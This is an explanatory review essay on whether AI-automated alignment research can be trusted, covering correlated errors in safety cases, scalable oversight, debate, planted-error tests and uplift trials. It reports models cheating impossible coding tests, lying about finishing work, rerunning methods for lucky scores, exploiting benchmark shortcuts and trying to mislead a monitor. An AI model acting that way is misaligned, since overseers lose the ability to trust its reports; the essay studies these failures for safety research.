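Bowkis and colleagues support this premise mainly with examples from the history of science, such as physicists' long acceptance of the aether. They don't measure how often alignment researchers misjudge their own field. Si and colleagues provide some support from a neighbouring field, where experts' first ratings of research ideas were mostly weak predictors of how the ideas would turn out.

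Keeping people in charge of the important judgements helps less than it might seem to. Early on, agents would do tasks that look well defined, such as automated red teaming, which means searching for ways to make a model misbehave. But the agent still has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a test environment, interpret what the model did and decide what to report, and anyone who relies on the report relies on those choices. Later, agents would invent research methods and draft the safety assessments, and people would mostly review the results, as a funding body does with its grants.

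The next premise is that training can reward mistakes that graders miss, as Wen and colleagues found with small models. Bowkis and colleagues give examples from models released in spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

Those rates come from tasks with no honest way to succeed, so they don't show how often the models would mislead anyone in ordinary research. Testers also caught the behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify. This part of the argument is plausible, but it is a forecast.

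### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

Human research also contains undetected errors, so the argument needs a reason to expect AI to do worse. The first reason Bowkis and colleagues give is the pressure to please reviewers. Scientists feel it too, but training shapes a model towards approval much more directly, so the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one example, an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so details that a human reviewer would never check might also reveal the test.

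The strangeness of AI mistakes seems a weaker reason for concern than the pressure to please. The danger is greatest while the mistakes are unfamiliar, because reviewers can search for a strange mistake once they know about it. People and AIs that make different mistakes can also sometimes catch each other's.

Review is also harder because agents can produce far more research than people can read carefully, and reviewers under pressure may check each piece less well. Some arguments about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) may also use concepts that people can't understand, in which case human reviewers couldn't find the error however much time they had.

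Mistakes can also spread through the measures researchers use. When Anthropic had agents work on ten known alignment failures, benchmarks and audits for those failures already existed. If agents start designing their own measures, a subtle flaw in one measure will affect every study that tries to improve scores on it.

These are reasons to expect human and AI research to differ, but Bowkis and colleagues don't report a direct comparison of the two. Such a comparison would have to count the errors that survived review, which requires finished studies whose flaws are already known.

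### Ten papers with one shared assumption

A safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is sound given its assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by AI agents, each giving evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Ten independent papers would together be very reassuring. But all ten might assume the same theory of what drives an agent's behaviour, and if that theory is wrong, they may all mislead in the same direction.

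A flaw shared by many papers can make a case for safety far more likely to fail. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the case rests on ten papers, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, and loses all its support only if all ten are wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw that makes all ten wrong at once, the chance is at least one in twenty, nearly 500,000 times as high.

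More generally, let q be the probability of the shared flaw, r the probability that a paper is wrong for some reason of its own, and n the number of papers. Then:

P(all wrong) = q + (1 − q) × rⁿ

If q is 5%, r must be about 15.8% to keep each paper's total chance of being wrong at 20%. The table compares papers that are equally reliable individually.

| Number of papers | Chance that all are wrong, independent errors | Chance that all are wrong, with a shared flaw |
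|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.01% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

If the papers share a flaw, those after the fifth add almost nothing. Adding one paper that also has a 20% chance of being wrong, but doesn't depend on the shared assumption, would lower the risk from 5% to 1%. So agents that can write a thousand papers in the time people need for ten may add very little to the case for safety unless some of the papers approach the question differently.

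The flaw would also be hard to notice in advance. In this example, the correlation between the errors of any two papers is only about 0.21. Checking papers in pairs can miss a connection altogether. For instance, three papers could each be wrong half the time, with the number of wrong papers always odd. The errors of any two would look independent, but all three papers would be wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as if all three were independent.

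If all ten papers are wrong, the agent might still be safe, but nobody would have a good reason to think so. Correlated errors make an assessment overconfident only when it treats the papers as separate confirmations of one conclusion. If the safety case needed every paper to be right, the shared flaw would raise the chance of that from 11% to 17%, because the errors would tend to occur together.

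Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to be more correlated than human research because agents share weights (the numbers that training adjusts), data and training methods. Human reviewers' biases and the methods that papers in any field share also add correlation. Papers can also become correlated suddenly. If several assume that a model can't manipulate its own training, they will all fail when a new model learns how.

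One reader of the paper compared this to how banks priced complex credit products before 2008. Analysts had estimated how closely losses would move together from data covering only a period of rising house prices. Each model seemed reasonable on its own, but the combined risk was far greater than the analysts thought. More careful arithmetic would not have helped, because the data included no fall in house prices.

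### Would anyone believe the assessment?

The last premise is that alignment research can't rely on later work to expose its mistakes, as most sciences can, because an overly optimistic assessment may lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error. A member of the same institute's alignment team makes a similar point in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can usually try something, see whether it works and adjust, but in alignment, trying the real thing may be unsafe.

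Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, is more optimistic in *Alignment is not solved*. He thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. That requires each generation's problems to appear while they are still small enough to fix. Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, partly because the models' intentions often show up in their reasoning. They doubt this will last once models exceed human ability.

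Leike also suggests ways to make up for models' weak research taste, such as letting them try many ideas, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition would catch results due to luck, like the best-of-many training runs in Epoch's test, but not a wrong assumption that every repetition shares. In the ten-paper example, repeating every paper's experiments could bring r close to zero without changing the 5%.

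Another reader of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues thought people would be less gullible than it suggests. They would trust AI research less because they would know it contains hidden errors, even if they couldn't find them. Millions of AI papers might change developers' minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. The main harm would then be lost productivity rather than false confidence. In that case, counting papers would overstate the uplift a thousandfold.

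Developers may well be too sceptical to accept an assessment at face value, but trusting every paper less doesn't correct for errors that the papers share. Suppose sceptical developers assume that each of the ten papers has a 50% chance of being wrong instead of 20%. If they still treat the papers as independent, they will put the chance that all ten are wrong at about 0.1%, when it is 5%. They would happen to reach 5% only if they assumed that each paper had a 74% chance of being wrong.

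### Starting with research that experiments can check

Carlsmith thinks there is a real chance of automating alignment research safely, but also considers failure plausible. His aim is an AI that can safely do this research as well as the best human experts. It wouldn't need to be superintelligent, and people could still check its work. He would start by automating research that can be checked by experiment or proof, then use the large amount of experimental work AIs could then do to learn how to check the rest.

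For example, agents could plant errors in philosophical arguments and see which methods of review find them. They could ask an AI to predict what will happen in a simulated society, then run the simulation. They could also train a model on problems that people can grade, test it on harder problems that people can still grade, and use the results to estimate how well it will do on problems that nobody can grade. Carlsmith hopes that the hardest part of automating conceptual research will turn out to be experimental.

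He is also somewhat reassured that companies face similar difficulties outside alignment. Anyone who wants AI to cure cancer or improve AI itself has to know whether its research is good, so he expects plenty of money for solving the problem. But he warns that companies may automate AI development long before biology, and that they may not get a second attempt after an error in alignment.

Bowkis and colleagues agree that training on easier tasks could work if researchers could predict how it carries over to harder ones. They doubt that current successes show this. Models write well, for instance, but developers could train for that directly because people can judge writing. A model that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests may learn little about honesty if the tests are poor.

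A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that a model that does well on problems of levels 1 and 2 may have learned to produce either good research or research that looks good to people. People can judge work at those levels well enough that both kinds of model get high marks for the same work. At level 3 the two kinds produce different work, and nobody can see the difference. The disagreement with Carlsmith is about whether experiments on checkable work can distinguish these models before anyone has to rely on them.

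Another exchange was about how much of ordinary science can be checked. A commenter had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals and found estimates of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. The commenter thought the shorter estimate came from measuring how quickly a chemical left the gap between two cells and wrongly assuming that it left mainly by reabsorption. Repeating both experiments would only reproduce both numbers, so to find the mistake, somebody had to ask whether the experiment measured what it was meant to measure.

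Carlsmith agreed that science needs this kind of thinking, but replied that once an AI suggests the explanation, researchers can probably test it. The commenter objected that although a person can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing an important idea, they can't check its claim that nothing is missing. This is a serious problem for safety assessments, because they have to establish something close to "we found no way for this to go wrong." Experts who rate existing arguments have the same problem, because they can't check for objections nobody has thought of.

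Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, since somebody has to join the evidence together. But he points out that engineers certify rockets and nuclear plants without first letting them fail, because they know enough from experiments to extrapolate a little further. If alignment research reached that stage, the final judgement would require only a small extrapolation. Bowkis and colleagues expect a much larger one, because the systems in question will differ from everything researchers could safely test.

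An engineer who tests physical AI systems suggested that part of the step is measurable. Testers can record which situations they have covered and whether the system behaved well in them, instead of forming one overall impression. The engineer conceded that these records don't help combine correlated evidence and can't show whether the tests are relevant to alignment.

### Whether earnest agents are good enough

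Clymer sets a lower standard by comparing AI agents with the human researchers they would replace, who are also biased and sometimes wrong. He argues that handing the research to the agents leaves people no worse off if the agents mostly try to do their job and continue to do so as the work gets harder.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, had challenged this idea in the comments on Clymer's earlier post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). He imagined that in 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, had wanted an AI to say honestly whether the organisation's forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive were groundless, but had trained the AI only on its own material. In his example, the organisation's judges always gave prizes to essays saying that the risk was even smaller than they thought. Yudkowsky asked how an AI trained on the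 judges' approval could learn better views than theirs.

Clymer proposes rewarding agents for how they form their views. Graders would judge whether an agent responds sensibly to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would use questions on which they have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid topics such as gun control. Developers could then test the agents by withholding all information from after 2020 and checking whether they rediscover important results or make better forecasts than people.

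Tests on past research are a strength of this proposal, because they compare agents' answers with one that the graders did not choose. But they work best for discoveries the field has since confirmed. For alignment research from 2020 to 2025, the answers counted as right partly reflect what today's researchers believe.

A commenter on the later post objected that graders can misjudge reasoning as well as conclusions. Training an agent to look as if it weighs evidence carefully may produce only the appearance of care. Clymer replied that agents trained to improve their work should find subtle mistakes whenever people would have found them. That holds only if the agents actually learn to weigh evidence carefully, and Carlsmith's plan faces the same uncertainty.

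Clymer disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues partly because of definitions. Their argument assumes that agents aren't scheming, but their definition of scheming still allows isolated misbehaviour, such as cheating to raise a score. Clymer sets a stricter condition, that agents must not be asking themselves how to get the highest possible score. An agent that shapes its research to please a grader might therefore meet Bowkis and colleagues' assumption but fail Clymer's condition. Clymer thinks AI may well be extremely eager to please by default. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 sided more and more with its grader during training, which suggests that Clymer's condition won't be easy to meet.

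Well-intentioned agents may still do unfamiliar work badly. A commenter on the earlier post imagined putting a kind and well-behaved musician in charge of the economy. If the musician made terrible decisions, nobody would conclude that the kindness had been fake. Clymer answered that developers must separately show that agents are as skilled as top human experts. That condition is reasonable, but showing such skill on hard-to-verify tasks requires the judgement that the agents were supposed to supply.

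A group of agents might be worse than a human research community even if each agent were as honest and skilled as a good researcher, because copies of one expert share that expert's blind spots. Clymer suggests training several agents under slightly different conditions and having them debate, but Bowkis and colleagues' concern about shared data and methods would still apply, perhaps strongly. The claim that people would be "no worse off" therefore depends on how many errors each agent makes and on whether those errors vary as much from agent to agent as they do among the people being replaced.

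### Help with the work, or trust in the result

Some commenters thought that agents could be very useful without anyone having to trust their conclusions. In the discussion of Clymer's later post, one guessed that agents that could do week-long machine learning tasks but had no interesting ideas of their own could speed up safety work by 5 to 10 times if they were cheap and fast enough. People would still choose the experiments and judge what the results meant.

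A critic replied that more than 90% of the work would have to consist of such tasks. Simple arithmetic supports most of this. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

A fivefold speed-up requires f to be 80%, and a tenfold one 90%, even before counting the time people spend explaining the tasks and checking the results. The critic believed that real progress depends on a deep human understanding of intelligence, which agents like these would hardly speed up. The other commenter thought that a lot of ordinary experimental work would reduce the risk without such understanding.

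That commenter's rough guess was that doing this work very well could lower the risk of an AI takeover from 50% to 5%. The critic thought a tenfold reduction couldn't be right, because the measures would tend to succeed or fail together. Both were guessing, but the same objection applies to the ten papers. Safeguards multiply the protection only if a single mistake can't defeat them all.

### When plausible research solves nothing

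Alignment researcher John Wentworth expects automated alignment research to fail mainly through "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but doesn't hold up. Fellow researcher Abram Demski quotes the argument at length in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025) and finds it plausible. In Wentworth's scenario, a company asks an early, powerful AI to solve the alignment problems of superintelligence, and the AI produces a persuasive but flawed answer. The company's alignment team has worked only on weaker systems and can't safely build a superintelligence to test the answer, so it believes the problem is solved and lets the AI improve itself further.

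Demski had seen a small version of this in his own work. When he asked models for new proofs, they often gave him plausible arguments that assumed the conclusion in one of their steps. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose proofs fooled him for a while, and he took longer to find the errors in proofs from OpenAI's o1. Those models are now far out of date, and AI has since produced mathematics as significant as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But a mathematician can check a counterexample, and Demski planned to ask for machine-checkable proofs if he could no longer spot the errors. So better mathematics doesn't show that models have become more reliable where such checks don't exist.

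One reply to Wentworth was that people would test AI on other problems first. If it solved old puzzles in physics or biology and made surprising predictions that came true, they would know it could produce more than slop. These results would be good evidence of ability, but they would be evidence about untestable alignment research only to the extent that performance carries over from work people can check.

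Another commenter asked why an AI that produces slop would be good at improving itself, since its ideas for better AI should fail just as its ideas for safety do. Demski replied that developers can quickly test whether a change makes a model better in the short term and discard the failures. Those tests would miss harmful effects that take longer to appear.

Demski concludes that safety researchers should help make AI reason more reliably, even if this also makes it more capable. He wants models to correct mistakes instead of defending them, and to recognize the limits of their knowledge. The same commenter thought this would simply bring dangerous AI closer, since better reasoning is what today's systems lack. In the commenter's view, it hardly matters whether an AI fails to solve alignment by giving a convincing wrong answer or by admitting that it doesn't know, because either way somebody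 will build the dangerous system before anyone has a solution.

Demski acknowledged that his position depends partly on an honest "I don't know" being much better than convincing slop. It would be much better if it led the company to stop, or at least wait. If the company would go ahead whatever its AI advised, more honest research would make little difference to the outcome.

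## Which checks help people catch convincing errors?

When a method is scored on a fixed test, a persuasive report can't raise its score, and people don't have to judge each new result themselves. Without such a test, a persuasive report can sway reviewers. AI can help them judge the results, or researchers can measure how often they get it wrong.

### Scoring agents on known alignment failures

Anthropic tried the first approach in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to correct ten known failures in small open models.

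For each failure, four AI "librarians" first surveyed the literature. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to raise a small model's scores on three to five benchmarks. An agent chose a method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. A monitoring model rejected code that broke the rules, for example by copying answers from a stronger AI. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it. Because the agents wrote each paper before seeing a score, they couldn't adjust the explanation to fit the result.

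The researchers measured progress on each benchmark as:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, so an agent couldn't succeed by mastering only one benchmark. For two benchmarks, the geometric mean is the square root of the product, so closing 80% of the gap on one and none on the other gives √(0.8 × 0) = 0. The table shows the best result for each failure.

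| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its writing | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
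| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's false belief | 26% |

The agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, so the best result may have been partly luck. The researchers therefore hid one benchmark per failure from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. Gains also carried over to larger models and to most of the audits, in which an AI model invents conversations that might provoke the bad behaviour.

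The agents also beat human researchers. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the best agent method did better on all seven. But the comparison was uneven because the agents could repeatedly see a score and revise their ideas, while the people couldn't. The result mainly shows how useful easy trial and error is.

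In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on audits of the same ten failures, close to the released model's 72%.

These scores can still miss damage. The researchers rejected methods that clearly harmed a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, but they all passed.

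Agents can also cheat. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent had rerun an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, but some agents imitated a benchmark in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported result. However, the same model powered the agents and confirmed the cases, so it may have overlooked tricks it doesn't recognise as cheating.

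A hidden test doesn't help if it has the same weakness as the visible one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes how this happened in Anthropic's earlier experiment on supervising a strong model with a weaker one. On a set of mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct, which let them score well without solving the intended problem. This shortcut also worked on the separate test questions. The agents also worked out some correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had not foreseen either trick.

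Chen and colleagues chose measurable failures partly so that a benchmark, rather than a fallible person, would decide whether a method worked. They had in mind Bowkis and colleagues' argument that automated research may mislead its reviewers. But people still have to choose the benchmarks, and an AI model grades the answers on some of them. Agents have nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training. The study is good evidence that benchmark scores can weed out bad methods for known problems, but conceptual questions have no such scores.

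### Critiques written by models

Where no score exists, a person has to judge the work. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods, often AI-assisted, that help people judge work they could not reliably judge alone.

A model can read a paper and list possible flaws, usually with the passage each one concerns. The reader then decides which comments are right. This saves effort because confirming a flaw is often easier than finding it. The check fails if the model overlooks the flaw, or mentions it among so many bad comments that the reader stops paying attention.

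Many of the comments AI checkers make are correct. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%). Users of a public reviewing tool were less impressed, giving 1.44 likes for every dislike. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that most complaints were about false alarms and nitpicking.

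*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that authors and organisers at AAAI-26, an AI conference, preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria. But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to contain technical errors, and 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught. An expert quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) thought that the AI reviews were very good on technical matters, but that the human ones made points that come only from years of experience.

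AI reviewers are riskier when they are the only judges. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which an automated review accepted ten of 37 papers written by autonomous systems. Human reviewers then found fabricated or unsupported claims in accepted papers.

None of these results shows that people judge a paper more accurately after reading an AI's critique. On conceptual questions, a critique may itself be convincing but wrong, like the one about the "ought" in Aunt Dahlia's first premise.

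### Debate between models

In a debate, two AI models defend different answers to a question, and a judge reads the exchange and picks one. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge may need to follow only one decisive objection. The method relies on a lie being harder to defend than to refute.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with a total of 507 people. Participants chose between two statements about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic passenger flight. About half started with a false belief about the subject. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each with three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Others questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned statement, true or false.

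*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) made the same comparison using claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| COVID-19, sceptical views | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |

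Debate did better in each row, although the difference for sceptical judges could be due to chance. The gain in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because those judges started below 50% and would have reached about 50% on average by ignoring the debate and guessing.

Judges did better in groups. When Carro and colleagues counted the votes of several people who had read the same debate, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%. Discussing the question afterwards didn't help. The effect of voting is easy to calculate for three judges who make independent errors and are each right with probability p:

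P(majority is right) = 3p² − 2p³

If three people vote independently and each has a 57.6% chance of being right, the majority is right 61.3% of the time. If each has only a 41.3% chance, the majority is right 37.1% of the time. Voting therefore lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong, and nobody can look up whether a conceptual question is one of them.

Debate was less reliable with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that drop could be due to chance. Group discussion also spread some errors. In groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In groups of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time, so discussion tended to correct mistakes.

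Earlier experiments that Carro and colleagues review suggest that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a hidden text. Without that advantage, debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

The experiments in the table used questions with known answers. Debate could also suit conceptual questions, because it gives a model a reason to look for an objection that nobody has raised. But two copies of one model may miss the same objection, and if both sides' answers depend on the same false assumption, neither gains by attacking it.

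### Splitting the work into parts

A person who can't judge a whole project may still judge its parts well enough to be useful. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 416 people and 3,957 items that had known answers, such as whether an AI agent's plan was safe. A model divided each task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. In another version, people saw up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. The researchers took the most common answer from three people as the group's judgement.

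| Kind of help | Overall accuracy, unaided and with help | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Accuracy when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task split into parts | 62.5% to 64.5% | 36.2% to 21.8% | Up 11.5 points |
| Candidate answers | 62.5% to 61.7% | 36.7% to 20.6% | Up 7.3 points |

The overall figures hide a large loss. The AI used for splitting tasks was right on 63.4% of the items when it worked alone, so the overall change was:

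0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 = 2.0 points

People gained by agreeing with the AI more often when it was right, but they corrected only 22% of its mistakes, down from 36%. For anyone worried about convincing errors, that drop matters more than the two-point gain. Shi and colleagues caution that they can't be sure the help caused these changes. One likely reason is that people had little left to do, since the model had already answered 96% of the parts on one set of questions.

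Splitting a check into smaller questions worked better in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, where people answered the questions themselves. The 119 inexperienced reviewers used an online tool to check reports of medical trials on nine points, such as whether the main outcome had changed. They judged 6.39 points correctly on average, compared with 5.03 in the journals' usual review. They had also taken a short training course, so the tool may not explain the whole difference.

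*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the drawbacks of dividing a check into parts. Each part gets only some of the reviewer's time, and a sound result passes only if it passes every partial check. If a reviewer correctly clears a sound part 95% of the time, a sound project with ten parts will pass only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

Reviewing work in separate parts can miss flaws that don't belong to any single part. For example, reviewers could approve each of ten papers without anybody asking whether all ten share a false assumption. Bowkis and colleagues add that even after splitting, some parts of a safety assessment will be matters of judgement. Splitting would be worthwhile if these parts were easier to judge than the whole, but they consider that an open question. They also note that debate and similar methods have no good way to recombine uncertain findings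 whose errors are related.

Other kinds of help have been disappointing even on questions with known answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display listed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies in which structured help had no overall advantage over simply consulting the AI.

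### Testing on problems with known answers

Researchers can also test the process that produces the results. They give an AI problems with known answers, similar to the ones it will face, and count its mistakes.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after the model's training data ends. An agent would get the notes and code from partway through a project and try to continue it, and researchers would compare its progress with people's. They also suggest using questions that specialists can answer but other people can't. Non-specialists could test an oversight method on these questions, and specialists could tell them how often it misled them.

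A clean record on such tests puts a limit on the error rate. If an AI makes no mistakes on n problems, the highest error rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 100 problems, p is about 3%. This figure applies to new work only if that work resembles the test problems, so a clean record in experimental research is weak evidence about conceptual questions. Tests with specialists can resemble conceptual work more closely because they can include philosophical arguments, but the specialists may share a mistake.

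### Planting errors

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss by deliberately adding errors to papers. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which the medical journal *BMJ* sent its reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors added. On average, reviewers found about three or fewer of the nine.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI systems. Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar test on papers from eight fields, and *To Err Is Human* ran one on AI papers.

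| Test | Reviewer | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| *BMJ* | Human reviewers | 29% to 33% |
| Litvak | Best AI system | 71% |
| Litvak | All AI systems together | 93% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Best AI system | 72% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Six models together | 83% |
| *To Err Is Human* | One AI checker | 60% |

The table shows that different AI systems miss different errors, and that using several systems finds more of them. It doesn't show that AI reviewers are better than people, because the papers and errors were different in each test.

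More comments also take more time to check. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, about 51 per paper, and nobody checked how many of the comments were right. A reader would have to go through all of them to find the 71 errors the system caught.

The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system pointed out that it was missing. This is a bad sign for safety assessments, where the worst flaw may be a possibility that nobody considered.

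The severity of an error also affects whether reviewers catch it. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested systems on papers in astrophysics and machine learning. The strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors. The weakest missed most errors even when they were blatant.

Planted errors also help to estimate how many real ones remain:

total real errors ≈ real errors found / share of planted errors found

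If reviewers find 70% of the planted errors and 14 real ones, the papers probably contained about 20 real errors, of which the reviewers missed about six. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. Litvak suggests making a separate estimate for each type of error, but notes that the formula gives no answer for a type that no reviewer finds, because the share found is zero.

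All these tests used scientific and technical papers. Researchers could also plant invalid steps in philosophical arguments, and Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team hide errors across a whole body of alignment research for another to find. This would not measure how well reviewers catch mistakes that both teams would make, because the first team can only plant errors it can think of.

### Having independent teams repeat the work

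A second team that repeats a project may expose a bug, a lucky result or a finding that holds only in one setting. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried two of their agents' methods on new kinds of data. One worked on both mathematics and programming, but the other failed on programming, which the original test hadn't revealed.

AI agents may be less independent than they seem. In Anthropic's August study, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique from earlier research. The agents had shared a literature survey and could read one another's results, so isolated agents might have produced more varied methods. In the earlier experiment, agents assigned different starting directions stayed more varied and scored higher than agents assigned none, which soon converged on a few ideas.

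People complement an AI model better than a second model does, at least on the questions Shi and colleagues used. On questions set aside for testing, at least one of two models was right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1% to 79.1% for one model and a group of three people. But people and AI still shared many errors, probably because some questions are hard for everyone. Across all the questions, one of the models and the people were both wrong 22% of the time, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

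Disagreement is useful only if somebody can tell who is right. Always choosing the correct side would have raised accuracy from 65.3% for the AI alone to 78%. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing, mostly based on how confident each side was, but on average even the best was slightly less accurate than always relying on the side that was more accurate overall. They could look up the answers afterwards to see who was right. If two teams disagree about a conceptual question, at least one of them has made a mistake, but repeating the work won't show which.

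## How should uplift on research be measured?

Better checks show how much of the finished work is sound, but measuring uplift also requires a fair comparison with work done without AI. Researchers have made such comparisons for programming and laboratory work, and every method they have used removes some biases but leaves others. In conceptual work, the people who score the results may also miss more mistakes in one group's work than in the other's.

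### What chance decides

Researchers can randomly assign which tasks a person does with AI, which people have AI, or which model each person uses. They can also study a change in AI access that happened for reasons unrelated to their research.

| What differs | What stays the same | What can still distort the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks: each person does some with AI and some without | The person | People hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI |
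| People: some have AI throughout and others never do | The tasks, if the researchers set them | People who rely on AI decline to take part, and the groups may differ in skill by chance |
| Models: everyone has AI, but not the same model | The tasks, and the use of some AI | The tasks may suit the newer model unusually well, and nobody works without AI |
| Access: a model appears or disappears for everyone | Most of the people | Other things may change at the same time |

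METR's programming trials randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI, and in the follow-up, developers held back the tasks they least wanted to do without it. METR (2026) has considered having each developer use AI for all their tasks or for none. This would remove the reason to hold back tasks, but people who rely on AI would have even more reason not to take part. The results would also be less precise, because differences in skill between developers would no longer cancel out. METR thinks that short, intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would make people more willing to follow the rules.

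Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 people could use only the internet. Both groups worked on five tasks, such as growing cells, over eight weeks.

The trial dealt with several problems that specialists described to Paskov and colleagues. One specialist expected complete beginners to gain little from AI until they had practised with it, and everyone in the trial had four hours of AI training before being assigned to a group. The control group's laptops blocked AI. Four people in that group still reported using it occasionally, but leaving them out didn't change any conclusions. The assessors didn't know which participants had access to AI.

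The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which only four people with AI and five without managed. With so few successes, AI could have made success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. Partial progress was more informative. The AI group did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, although the steps aren't independent, because someone who gets stuck early also misses the later ones. A study of difficult research questions would also need a way to score incomplete answers.

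Researchers often work in groups, so a study can also assign AI access by team. In Project Fetch, Anthropic had teams of its employees program a robot dog to find and retrieve a beach ball, with or without Claude. The drawback is a smaller sample, since 40 people in teams of four would provide only ten units to compare.

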